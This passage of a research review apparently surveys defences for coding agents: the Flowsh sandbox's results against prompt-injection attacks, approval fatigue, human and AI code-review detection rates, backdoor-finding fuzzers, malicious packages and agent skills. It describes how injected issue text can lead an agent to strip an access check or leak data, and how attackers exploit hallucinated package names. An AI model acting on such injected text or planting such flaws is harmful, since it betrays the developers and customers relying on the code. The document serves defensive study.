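| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 | 0 of 40 |

None of the 19 attacks succeeded against Flowsh. The number of runs in the last column varies because the researchers excluded runs in which the injected text never reached the model.

Compared with the sandbox that allows everything, Flowsh cut approval requests by a factor of 5.8 on the researchers' own tasks and 22.5 on Terminal-Bench. The completion rate fell by 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points. Part of the loss on Terminal-Bench has little to do with labels. Of Flowsh's 86 failed runs there, 21 failed because they needed a program to keep running in the background, and Flowsh ends every program when its command finishes. Flowsh also took 17% to 34% longer on the tasks it completed.

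These completion rates depend on a user being available to approve legitimate requests. Without one, Flowsh completed only 58.8% of the researchers' own tasks. It succeeded in all 24 runs that did not combine untrusted and private data, but in only 6 of the 27 that did. A coding agent that reads public issues while working on a private project would often combine the two.

Simple connection limits did about as well as Flowsh against these particular leaks. The sandbox based on Claude Code's settings stopped every leak that reached the model, and its three failures were repeat runs of one attack that changed a code editor's settings file. With no user to approve requests, this sandbox also completed more ordinary tasks than Flowsh, with 76.5% against 58.8% on the researchers' own tasks and 64.8% against 61.8% on Terminal-Bench. Flowsh did better only when a user was available to approve requests,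 and it then needed far fewer approvals. All eight leak attacks sent data to the attacker's own server, so the test doesn't show how either defence would handle a leak like the Cowork case. Flowsh gives each website a single label, so it could miss a leak to the attacker's account on a site that was allowed to receive the data.

The result also depends on whether the researchers labelled everything sensibly. For example, they treated package repositories as trusted, so installing a harmful package from one would not have changed the agent's label to untrusted.

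### The invoice function under Flowsh

All 11 attacks on files targeted places where a change can make code run later, such as the scripts that start when a developer saves a version. A coding task seldom needs to change these files, so Kim and colleagues could list them in advance and require approval for any change to them. None of the attacks planted a flaw in ordinary source code.

In the tested setup, untrusted text could influence any file in the working directory except the protected ones. Suppose the invoice company's agent reads the stranger's issue and rewrites the download function without the ownership check. Flowsh would mark the file as untrusted and apply the change without asking anyone, just as it would with a correct fix.

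The company could add its source files to the protected list. Flowsh would then hold back the change and ask the developer, who would have a chance to stop the backdoor. But Flowsh would give the same warning for a correct fix, because it has no rule about who may download an invoice.

Like the record that Biba described, the label could help an investigator later. But Flowsh stores labels with the files on the agent's machine. Git, the version-control program behind GitHub, doesn't record such labels, so the reviewer of the pull request would not see them.

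Other recent systems leave the same question open. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent copy a quotation from an issue as plain data but requires authorisation for the exact effect of a patch. In 400 coding episodes, no unauthorised action got past the checks, and the agent completed 231 tasks safely. But Santos-Grueiro says that a patch with valid authorisation can still be wrong. A separate validator has to decide which effects are acceptable, and for the invoice function it would need the missing ownership rule.

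APPA is meant to limit what an agent can take in from untrusted text. It creates a temporary branch of the agent to read the text, and that branch can return only an answer in a fixed format. None of the attacks succeeded in 1,320 protected test episodes. However, Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that a hijacked branch can return an answer that is allowed but false. If the invoice company used such a branch to find out which function was failing, the stranger could still direct the agent to the wrong one.

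### The person who approves

Flowsh's approval figures come from a simulated user who refused every request that the attack had influenced and approved all the others. Real users are much less careful.

Anthropic reports that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. To reduce careless approvals, the company added a sandbox that lets the agent work freely within set limits, which cut the number of requests by 84%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a more recent approval rate of 97%, though most of the commands were probably safe.

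An experiment in the same announcement gives stronger evidence of carelessness. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap between the testers and the check may differ in practice, because the testers had little to lose on projects that weren't their own and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. But the decline over a session supports the idea that frequent requests wear people down.

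If Flowsh's users refused dangerous requests as rarely as these testers did, most of the 19 attacks would succeed whenever a user was there to approve them. Flowsh might do better because it interrupts people less often and shows them which files would change and where data would go. In 39 of the 45 attack runs with a simulated user, the first request the user saw was for the attack itself. But Kim and colleagues say nobody has tested whether the extra information improves people's decisions.

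Adding a warning to every fix based on a public issue could make matters worse, because most of those fixes would be harmless and developers would come to expect that. People seem to engage more with plans than with individual permission requests. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of permission requests. A plan may therefore be a better place to ask who should be able to download an invoice, although an agent could follow a good plan and still leave out the access check.

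A system can guard against leaks without relying on the user. Anthropic designed its automated check never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, so a user who wants to send them has to turn the check off or run the command personally. This rule rarely gets in the way of most users, because their work seldom requires sending such material out. A similar ban on changing source code would stop a coding agent from doing its job.

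### What can still be undone

Flowsh checks network requests before they leave but file changes only after the command has finished. Kim and colleagues chose this order because nobody can take back information once another server has it. A file change in the temporary layer has not yet affected anything outside the sandbox, so Flowsh can discard it.

A proxy that checks for leaks therefore has to decide about each request immediately, using only the information available at that moment. A wrong decision can be permanent, because a company can cancel a stolen token but can't take back a stolen design document or customer list.

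Defenders have far more time to stop changed code. Anyone who handles it between the end of the command and the release can easily discard it, but only if someone notices that the function no longer checks who owns the invoice.

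## Tests of reviewers and tools on planted code

Researchers measure how often reviewers and tools notice flaws before release by testing them on code with known flaws, which the researchers often planted themselves. Detection rates in these tests range from 3% to over 90%, depending on the flaw and on the reviewer or tool.

### What people notice when they review code

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. The instructions didn't mention security. The code each participant reviewed contained an ordinary bug and a vulnerability caused by failing to check user input. For 80 participants, the vulnerability was SQL injection, a well-known flaw that lets input alter a database query. For the other 66,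 the program accepted any whole number as an amount, so a user could gain by entering a negative one.

In the first review, 52 of the 80 participants shown the SQL injection (65%) noticed it, while only 14 of the 66 shown the missing check on the amount (21%) did. The two groups found the ordinary bug about equally often, so a difference in effort probably doesn't explain the gap. Participants who spotted the SQL injection often said that it was common and easy to recognise. The missing check has no familiar pattern, so to notice it a reviewer has to ask which amounts a user should be able to enter, much as a reviewer of the invoice function has to ask who should be able to download which invoice.

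The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and let those who had missed it look again. This helped 13 of the remaining 28 people find the SQL injection, but only 7 of the remaining 52 find the missing check. About two thirds of the people who could have found the missing check never did, even when they knew the code was vulnerable. Some had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

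Reviewers don't normally know that a change contains a vulnerability, but a company can always ask them to look for one. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of such a request. Its 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of user-registration code that contained two flaws. The code wrote the user's password and email address to a log when a database error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated hash function.

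| Instructions | Participants | Found the password in the log | Found the outdated hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Focus on security | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Focus on security, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Focus on security, with seven items relevant to this code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The paper describes this as making detection eight times more likely, but the eightfold increase is in the odds. The share of people who found the outdated hash roughly tripled. The checklists added no significant benefit, although both included items that pointed to the two flaws.

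Only one of the 33 people without security instructions noticed the password in the log. That person worked at a bank that already warned its staff by email about logging sensitive information. Peng and colleagues found that exposing sensitive information, for example in a log, was the easiest flaw to make coding agents write. A company that relies on ordinary review may therefore be weakest against one of the attacks most likely to succeed.

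These rates won't carry over exactly to a company's own reviews. The participants were volunteers who had never seen the project, and their findings had no consequences. But the short changes and known types of flaws should have made the task easier. The results from reviewers given no security instructions may be closer to everyday practice, since Braz and colleagues cite a finding that only about 1% of review comments in the Chromium browser project concerned possible security flaws.

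Reviewers miss vulnerabilities even when their only task is to find them. In an experiment published in 2013, 30 hired developers each examined a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none of them found all seven. More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that didn't exist, so some of the better results may have come from being more willing to report a problem.

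### Reviewers miss secrets too

Secrets written into code should be easier to catch than a missing check, because a scanner can search for many of them. In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026) examined 4,022 pull requests from coding agents and found that automated and human review together missed 81.1% of the real leaked credentials before the code was merged. People working alongside the agents introduced about two thirds of the leaked credentials.

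This is strong evidence that projects can miss leaks even when a mechanical check could catch them. The miss rate is close to that in the 2022 experiment, where 79% of reviewers without security instructions overlooked the outdated hash, though the settings are too different for a direct comparison. The two problems differ in what a project can do about them. For leaks, it can add a secret scanner, however imperfect, to every pull request without deciding how its application should behave.

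### AI reviewers

*PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 208 attacks against ten open-source projects. A coding agent looked for risks specific to each project, such as ways around its permission checks or payment rules, then wrote a malicious change and a program to exploit it. The researchers kept an attack only if the exploit failed on the original code and worked on the changed code, and the changed code still passed the relevant tests from the project's own test suite.

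When each attack came in a single pull request, the six combinations of review tool and model performed as follows:

| Review tool | Model | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% |
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% |
| Copilot code review | GPT-5.4 mini | 64% |
| Copilot code review | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61% |
| OpenCodeReview | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% |
| OpenCodeReview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 42% |

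A review counted as a detection only if another AI model judged that it identified what the attack made possible. Reviews that flagged the right lines but described the problem only vaguely didn't count.

These results weaken the argument that a reviewer can catch a backdoor only if somebody has written down the rule it breaks. The reviewers had no list of what each project should forbid, yet the best of them identified the flaw in about four of every five attacks. They could read the rest of the repository, which often implies rules that no document states. If every other function in the invoice application checks who owns a record, a careful reviewer may well flag the download function for omitting that check.

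Some of the misses were errors of judgement. In one case, an AI reviewer accurately described changes that weakened a login feature, but it treated them as a deliberate trade-off between security and convenience and reported no problem. Trad and colleagues found the same kind of misjudgement behind most of the attacks their models missed. Even when a reviewer is looking at the right lines, it may need to know what the project's owners would accept.

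*SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on about 1,000 pull requests that undid past security fixes and came with misleading descriptions. The models' instructions were for an ordinary review and didn't mention security. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were the most robust, and for many types of flaw the strongest models rejected nearly every malicious pull request. Weaker models approved far more. The strongest models usually recognised SQL injection as a security problem, but they often rejected memory errors as ordinary bugs, without explaining how an attacker could use them.

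Several features of the test affect these results. The researchers began with 2,250 pull requests and dropped more than half because both Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano had rejected them. Those two models were also among the eight in the final test, so the selection lowered their scores and exaggerated the gap between them and the strongest models. The flaws and their fixes were public, so all the models may have had an advantage from seeing them during training. Undoing a fix also often means deleting a protection, which a reviewer can see in the diff, whereas a new feature that never had the protection shows no deletion.

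Stronger AI review seems to be narrowing the gap between how hard backdoors and leaks are to catch. In PRWeaver, switching the same tool from Haiku 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 raised detection from 67% to 79%. Neither benchmark included the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which could plausibly detect most of the attacks in both.

Neither benchmark measured false alarms. A model that rejected every pull request would get a perfect rejection rate in the test by Melo and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues didn't penalise reviewers for warning about problems that didn't exist. A company needs to know the false alarm rate before it can let an AI reviewer block changes. Without that rate, the comparison with leaks is also incomplete, because a search for a canary is useful in large part because its matches are almost never wrong.

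### ROSA: finding a backdoor by running the program

Unlike a reviewer, who reads code, a fuzzer runs it on many generated inputs. Ordinary fuzzers are unsuitable for finding backdoors because they look mainly for crashes, and a well-made backdoor works without crashing the program.

Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues (2025), in *ROSA*, looked for a different sign, an input that leads a program to make different system calls than similar inputs do. System calls are a program's requests to the operating system to do things like open a file or start another program. For example, any wrong password should produce an error message, so if one particular wrong password makes the program run a command instead, something is probably amiss.

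ROSA doesn't know in advance which inputs should lead to the same result, so it estimates this from the paths they take through the code:

1. It fuzzes the program for one minute and saves inputs that take different paths, together with the kinds of system call each one causes. A backdoor is unlikely to go off in so short a time.
2. It fuzzes the program again for several hours. For each new input, it finds the saved input that took the most similar path.
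3. It compares the system calls of the two inputs. If one causes a kind of system call that the other doesn't, ROSA reports the pair.
4. It removes reports that look like duplicates, and a person checks the rest.

ROSA measures how similar two paths are by counting the steps that appear in only one of them. In the paper's example, a new input triggers steps 1, 2, 3 and 4. Saved input A triggers steps 1 and 3, a difference of two, and saved input B triggers only step 2, a difference of three. ROSA therefore compares the new input with A. It reports the new input because that input makes the program open a file and read from it, whereas A only makes the program open a file.

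The researchers tested ROSA on 17 backdoors, seven real and ten artificial. A researcher who hadn't worked on the tool planted nine of the artificial ones. ROSA found all 17, though it found one, in a router's web server, only when the researchers gave the fuzzer specially chosen starting inputs. Of 180 runs of up to eight hours each, 156 succeeded, taking an hour and a half on average. ROSA flagged the backdoor whenever the fuzzer triggered it, which never happened in the 24 failed runs.

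With ROSA, a person had to check about seven reports on average, at roughly two minutes each. An older tool called Stringer, which searches a program for suspicious pieces of text, found only four of the 17 backdoors and left an average of 308 pieces of text to check. ROSA is practical for an occasional audit of an important program, but hours of fuzzing and several manual checks would be too much for every commit in an active project.

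### Lily: comparing the old version with the new

A project that checks each change as it arrives can compare the new code with the previous version, which ROSA doesn't use. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a tool built around this comparison. Lily takes about ten minutes, a normal length for the fuzzing that some projects already run on new commits.

1. Lily starts with inputs saved from fuzzing earlier versions. It runs them on the new version and records the set of system calls that each one causes. These sets represent the new version's normal behaviour.
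2. It fuzzes the new version for ten minutes. If an input causes a set of system calls that is already on the list of normal behaviour, Lily treats the input as safe.
3. If the set isn't on the list, Lily runs the same input on the old version. If the old version makes the same kinds of system call, the change didn't cause the behaviour, and Lily again treats the input as safe.
4. Otherwise it reports a possible backdoor and picks out the changed lines that are most likely to be responsible.

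In symbols, let *new*(x) and *old*(x) be the sets of system calls that the two versions make on input x, and let N be the collection of normal sets from step 1. Lily reports x only if both of these hold:

- *new*(x) is not in N, so the behaviour is unusual for the new version.
- *new*(x) ≠ *old*(x), so the behaviour is new.

Legitimate changes often meet only one condition. A new feature adds new behaviour, but that behaviour counts as normal if the saved inputs already exercise it. A rare error may cause unusual system calls, but it probably caused them before the change too.

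Researchers tested Lily, a tool that uses fuzzing to detect backdoors, on 13 open-source programs from the ROSA benchmark. They used 432 safe commits and 13 backdoored ones, plus 50 safe releases and 50 backdoored ones, and checked each 20 times because fuzzing is partly random. Three of the 13 backdoors reproduced real attacks, on PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd. Lily detected the backdoor in 90% of the runs on backdoored commits and 83% of the runs on backdoored releases, and it found every backdoor at least once. The false alarm rates were 0.2% for commits and 4.3% for releases.

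Those low rates depend on requiring both conditions, as the researchers showed by trying each one alone:

| What triggers an alarm | Safe commits flagged | Safe releases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour unusual for the new version | 14% | 20% |
| Behaviour that the old version lacked | 10% | 58% |
| Both | 0.2% | 4.3% |

A release collects many changes, so it's no surprise that most releases do something new.

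The false alarms also came from only a few commits and releases. Only seven of the 432 safe commits ever caused one, and most of the alarms came from very large merges in PHP. Two releases of an audio library produced 40 of the 43 false alarms on releases. Another project might therefore get almost no false alarms, or get the same one every time it runs the tool.

Lily's reports are short enough to check easily. They averaged at most 12 lines for each program, although the releases differed from their predecessors by about 1,600 to more than two million lines. Those few lines revealed the backdoor in every report the researchers inspected. The AI and human reviewers in the other experiments had far fewer than two million lines to search.

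The 90% figure is an average over only 13 backdoors, each of which Lily detected in 65% to 100% of runs. The same research group created both the tool and the benchmark. The results are good evidence that Lily can find this kind of backdoor, but little evidence of how common this kind is among the backdoors attackers plant.

### Why the missing ownership check leaves no trace

Most of the backdoors in the benchmark make a program do something it normally wouldn't, such as an image library running commands or a database deleting a user's files. Kokkonis and colleagues argue that any meaningful backdoor must make system calls, because a program can't affect anything outside itself without them. The invoice function also makes system calls, but they are the same ones it makes in normal use.

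Suppose the fuzzer logs in as one customer and requests another customer's invoice. The old version refuses, while the new version reads the invoice and sends it. This new behaviour meets one of Lily's conditions. But customers downloading their own invoices trigger the same set of system calls, which is already in N, so Lily would treat the request as safe.

The company could drop the condition about unusual behaviour and report all new behaviour. Lily might then flag the invoice request, if the fuzzer could log in as a customer and happened to request the right file. But on the tested programs, this setting also flagged 10% of safe commits and 58% of safe releases. A reviewer would learn from the report only that the program now sends a file it used to refuse to send, which could equally be the result of a bug fix.

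Many other flaws leave system calls unchanged. Replacing a strong hash function with an outdated one changes a calculation inside the program, as does removing the check on a negative amount. The ROSA paper notes that attackers can plant a bug on purpose, which is easier to deny than an obvious backdoor, and that established bug-finding tools can detect such bugs. The tools work for memory errors, which often crash a program under test, but a download function that returns the wrong invoice doesn't crash.

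### How many alarms would be real

If backdoors are rare enough, most alarms will be false even when the false alarm rate is very low. Nobody knows the true rate of backdoors, but suppose that one commit in 10,000 contains one. Lily would have a 90% chance of catching that commit and would also flag about 20 of the 9,999 safe ones (0.2%), so only about 4% of its alarms would be real.

More generally, if p is the share of commits with a backdoor, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

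share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The answer depends heavily on p:

| Commits with a backdoor | Real alarms per 10,000 commits | False alarms per 10,000 commits | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 | 20 | 4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09 | 20 | 0.5% |

A tool whose alarms are 96% false can still be worth running, because checking 21 alarms per 10,000 commits, each pointing to about a dozen lines, takes little work compared with reading every commit closely. Other methods would create far more work. Kokkonis and colleagues cite an earlier tool that looks for unusual behaviour by contributors, which detected 79% of attacks but flagged about 11% of harmless cases. At that rate, 10,000 commits would produce more than 1,000 false alarms.

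If a company merged 30,000 changes a day, the figure Manji cites for Anthropic, and one change in 10,000 had a backdoor of the right kind, it would get about 60 false alarms and around three real ones from Lily every day. Someone who has dismissed 20 harmless alarms in a row may dismiss the next one too, much as Anthropic's testers grew careless with permission requests.

Leaks can be as rare as backdoors, and the same formula applies to them. But for a random canary, f is so close to zero that nearly every match is a real leak, even if only one session in a million leaks anything. A company can therefore act on a match automatically, for instance by cancelling a token, without having someone check the alarm first.

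AI reviewers now have a fairly high detection rate (d), but their false-alarm rate (f) is unknown. If one pull request in 10,000 were malicious, a reviewer that detected 79% of attacks, like the best one in PRWeaver, would have to wrongly flag no more than about one safe pull request in 600 for its alarms to be as reliable as Lily's.

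## Malicious dependencies: what registries and scanners record

With a malicious dependency, the harmful code is in a separate package. Suppose the invoice company's agent fixes the download bug by adding a package that converts accented letters to plain ones. A reviewer can see the new line that names the package, and a program can check the name against a list of known malicious packages, so in this respect the attack is easier to catch than a missing ownership check. But the reviewer will probably never open the package's code, and a package published this morning won't be on any list yet.

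Developers download most packages from public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A single line naming one package can bring in many others, because packages depend on other packages. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the average npm package implicitly trusts 79 others. A safe package can also turn malicious in a later version. If a project accepts new versions automatically, the malicious version arrives without any change to the project's repository that someone could review.

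### Lists of known malware

GitHub's Dependabot compares a project's dependencies with a list of malicious packages and alerts the project to any match. The list originally covered only npm. GitHub's *Dependabot alerts on malicious packages across more ecosystems* (2026) announced in July that the list now also includes reports collected by the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The alerts are off by default.

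GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* explains that malware reports are published without a person reading each one, because a package may be stealing credentials while a review is under way. Some reports are wrong, so GitHub halts any unusually large batch and can withdraw a whole batch at once. For ordinary vulnerabilities, curators check details such as the affected versions before publication. A malware report needs less judgement because it mostly identifies a package as malicious.

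### How many there are and how long they last

GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* counts 7,197 malware advisories for npm in 2025, 69% more than in 2024. The security company ReversingLabs found over 10,000 malicious open-source packages in 2025, about 90% of them on npm, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026). ReversingLabs' count for PyPI fell from 1,575 to 891. A few large campaigns can change these totals a lot. One such campaign, Shai-hulud, compromised more than 1,000 npm packages.

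Two scans of PyPI give a rough idea of how common malware is among new uploads. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) covered 91,949 packages over 37 days and found about 2.5 malicious ones a day, or one in 1,000. *MalGuard* (2025) confirmed 113 malicious packages among 64,348, or one in about 570. Both rates are minimums because they exclude any malware the scans missed.

The time malware stays available varies from hours to years:

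| Malware | Time until removal or quarantine | Measured from |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions of LiteLLM, 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Upload |
| Malicious versions of Telnyx, 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | Upload |
| 41 malicious releases of existing packages, 2018–2026 | Median 3.1 hours, at most 2.5 days where known | Upload |
| Malware reports to PyPI, 2025 | 66% within 4 hours, 92% within 24 hours | Report |
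| A package that stole cloud credentials, 2021–2024 | More than three and a half years | Arrival on PyPI |

The first two rows come from PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). Attackers had used stolen credentials to add malware to two popular packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx. Thirteen users reported LiteLLM, the first of them 79 minutes after the upload. Reports from a group of trusted reporters triggered an automatic quarantine of Telnyx. PyPI also relies on outside researchers who regularly scan its packages.

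Even a fast response came too late for many users. People downloaded the malicious LiteLLM versions more than 119,000 times in those two and a half hours, and the malware collected credentials as soon as it was installed.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed the 41 releases in the third row from 12 attacks that used stolen credentials. Many of the packages were popular, which probably helped people notice the malware quickly. The 2025 figures, from PyPI (2025), exclude the time each package was available before anyone reported it. The last row, an older case recounted in *CHASE* (2026), shows that even a package that steals data can go unnoticed for years. It had 37,100 downloads before its discovery. None of these figures includes undiscovered packages.

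Removing a malicious package from one site may not end the danger. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) found that malicious modules for the Go programming language often stayed available from a download server long after their source had disappeared from GitHub.

A project can protect itself by refusing any release that is less than a day old. Santos-Grueiro calculates that this delay would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases, and a seven-day delay would have kept out 40. A delay would also hold back urgent security fixes unless the project exempted them. It works only if somebody else discovers the malware in the meantime. Other people can detect a package that steals credentials on installation, but they may not notice one that just leaves out a safety check.

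### What known malware does

Guo, Liu and colleagues collected 6,420 malicious versions of npm packages, mostly published between 2021 and 2025, and classified their behavior. About 68% sent data to the attacker, and 72% used scripts that npm runs automatically during installation. The researchers don't report how many did both, but the two figures imply at least 40%. This kind of theft sends data over the network, often within moments of installation, so a firewall or network monitor may detect it.

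None of the study's 11 categories describes a package that quietly weakens the application using it. This doesn't show that such packages are rare, because the collection includes only malware somebody had already reported. The experts who reviewed it judged the places where two scanners had found sensitive operations, such as running a command or sending data. A package that left out a security check would probably never have entered the collection.

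The study also tested scanners on these packages and on 7,288 popular packages that were presumed safe:

| Scanner | Malicious versions detected | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Packj, without running the package | 98.7% | 50.4% |
| IntelGuard | 93.8% | 98.2% |
| GuardDog | 89.9% | 97.0% |
| SocketAI, rebuilt from its paper | 44.4% | 98.2% |

Malicious and harmless packages use the same basic operations, so a scanner has to infer what an operation is for. This is easier when a package both collects data and sends it out. The scanners detected 85% of these packages on average, but only 40% of those that collected data without sending it. Some other kinds of harm were harder to detect. For example, IntelGuard found 98.5% of the packages that sent data out but only 62.5% of those that inserted malicious content into web pages.

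IntelGuard and SocketAI use the same AI model. The main difference is that IntelGuard first retrieves examples of known malware for comparison, and Guo, Liu and colleagues credit this for IntelGuard's much higher detection rate. Retrieval should help less with a harmful package that doesn't resemble known malware. GuardDog's score may be slightly too high, because the researchers used it as one of two scanners to prepare the dataset.

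These scanners would produce many false alarms if a registry ran them on every upload. IntelGuard wrongly flagged 108 of the safe packages, or 1.5%. If one upload in 1,000 were malicious, only about 6% of its alarms would be real. The true share of real alarms might be higher, since popular packages tend to cause more false alarms. The detector in *One Detector Fits All*, tuned for a false alarm rate of 0.1%, did much better when it scanned PyPI, averaging about two false alarms and 2.5 real finds a day.

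### Packages that models make up

A coding agent can also choose a bad package without being attacked. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register one of those names and wait for someone to install it.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) checked the package names in almost 200,000 programming answers from five models against the live registries. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the mentions referred to packages that didn't exist. All five models invented the same 104 names, so a single malicious package registered under one of those names could reach users of several companies' models.

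Most package names that models invent are still unregistered. Only 25 of the 2,282 names that Churilov tracked, about 1%, had an owner six months later, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names previously used for malware.

These rates are for models answering a single question. An agent can search the registry or see an installation fail, so it may use invented names less often, but Churilov didn't test agents. The models date from October 2025 to March 2026, and newer ones may also do better.

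Checking whether a package exists is easy to automate, but it doesn't show that the package is safe. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the package names hallucinated by small, locally run models already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI. An attacker who can inject instructions doesn't need to wait for a hallucination, as the package attack in the CARI benchmark showed.

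### Malicious add-ons for coding agents

The skill files that users add to coding agents are dependencies too. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, assembled 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 that were presumed harmless. They generated 3,214 of the malicious ones with an AI model and tested each by running it:

1. They installed the skill in an isolated environment and gave a real coding agent a request that matched the skill's advertised purpose.
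2. Monitoring software recorded the files, programs and network connections that the agent used.
3. A program searched the record for expected signs of harm, such as a connection to a particular server. An AI model also judged whether the expected behaviour had occurred.
4. The skill entered the benchmark if either check confirmed the behaviour.

With a few retries allowed, 94.5% of the skills containing harmful code passed, compared with 75.8% of those that relied only on harmful instructions. The 75.8% figure is weaker evidence that the attacks worked, because a skill also passed if the agent recognised the instructions and refused to follow them.

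Another 703 skills were real malware from public sites, and two researchers checked them by reading the files. (The remaining 27 came from the test suites of existing detectors.) In 86.3% of the real cases, the skill claimed to need another program, and that program was the malware. This is much like a malicious package, except that the agent may install it as part of the user's task. Two accounts published 81% of the real skills, so the sample represents a few large campaigns better than it represents attackers in general.

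A detector's score depended heavily on which skills the researchers counted:

| Detector | All malicious skills detected | Real ones detected | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's scanner with an AI model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 36.6% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% | 15.5% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 0.1% |

VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus programs, did well on the real skills because it recognised the malware they delivered. It detected 99.3% of the real skills that delivered malware this way, but only three of the 18 whose main purpose was to send out data. Even data theft can therefore escape a tool that looks for known malicious files. GuardDog caught 90% of the malicious npm versions but only 15% of the skills.

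Among the scanners built for skills, Sentry's scanner with an AI model had the highest overall detection rate, at 98.4%, but it also flagged 23% of the harmless skills. Guo, Jia and colleagues think the basic difficulty is that the same action can be normal in one skill and harmful in another, so a scanner has to determine whether the skill's advertised task justifies the action.

The benchmark has no category for skills that make an agent write subtly flawed code. The closest is content manipulation, in which a skill makes the agent add biased or false material to its output. Cisco's scanner caught 32% of these and AI-Infra-Guard caught 36%, far below their overall rates. Sentry's scanner caught more than 91%, so AI detectors can catch this kind of harm, though a company would have to tolerate many false alarms.

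### Lockfiles, hashes and signatures

A lockfile records the exact version of every package a project uses, along with a hash of each package file. If somebody later substitutes a different file, its hash won't match and the installer can reject it.

PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations during the attack automatically took the latest version. An existing lockfile would have protected many of these users by keeping their projects on the old, safe version. But a developer who updated the lockfile during the two and a half hours of the attack could have recorded the malicious version, and its hash would then have matched at every later installation.

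A signature adds evidence about where a file came from. Some packages carry an attestation, a signed record of the automated process that built and published them. PyPI says 17% of uploads in 2025 had one. Attestations can expose a release that someone published with a stolen password from outside the project's usual process, but they don't help if the attacker controls that process. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for these records, describes how attackers published 84 malicious packages, all with valid attestations, through the real release process of TanStack, a set of web development tools. In npm malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026, Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions that attackers had published through projects' own approved publishing systems, possibly including some of TanStack's. A signature also wouldn't have exposed the backdoor in XZ Utils,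 a compression library, because a maintainer entitled to sign releases planted it.

A missing attestation is also an unreliable warning. The package installer pnpm has an optional rule that rejects a release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one. It would have flagged 17 of Santos-Grueiro's 41 malicious releases, but the attackers had enough access to get around it in 15 of those cases. The rule also rejected a real security fix for semver, a widely used package, as a "possible package takeover", because a maintainer had published the fix by hand. Publishing records alone don't show whether a release like this came from the maintainer or from someone who stole the maintainer's password.

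The same checks can protect coding agents' rule files. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) examined 6,145 agent configuration files on GitHub and found that about 10% were exact copies of files in unrelated projects. Madatha proposes hashes and lockfiles for them, so that a company can tell when a file differs from the version it approved. Hashes won't detect bad advice about access checks if it is in the approved version, because every copy will still match.

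## Real cases: how leaks and planted code came to light

People planted backdoors in open-source software long before anyone used coding agents. Kokkonis and colleagues report that maintainers and users found some of the best-known ones through manual inspection and chance. Their tool, Lily, detected copies of several of these backdoors.

### Three backdoors that people planted

vsFTPd is a program for running a file server. In 2011, attackers broke into the server that distributed it and put out a release with a backdoor, which gave full control of the machine to anyone who logged in with a particular username. The release was available for several days. Attackers had done much the same to ProFTPD, another file server program, the year before. In both cases they tampered with the package that people downloaded, so a developer who reviewed the project's repository would have found nothing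 wrong.

In 2021, attackers broke into the code server for PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. They changed the repository itself, adding code that would have let outsiders run commands on those sites' servers. Any developer could see the changes in the project's public history, and somebody caught them before they reached an official release.

In 2024, the compression library XZ Utils had a backdoor that weakened the login checks of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers. The backdoor was active only when OpenSSH used the library, so tests of the library alone would probably have missed it. It was discovered because of unusually slow performance. A more efficient backdoor might have lasted longer, and many harmful changes don't slow a program at all. For example, removing the ownership check from the invoice function would, if anything, make downloads slightly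 faster.

All three backdoors gave an outsider access to entire machines, so anyone who read the code could tell they were deliberate, whereas a missing check could be an honest mistake.

### The incident at the AI Security Institute

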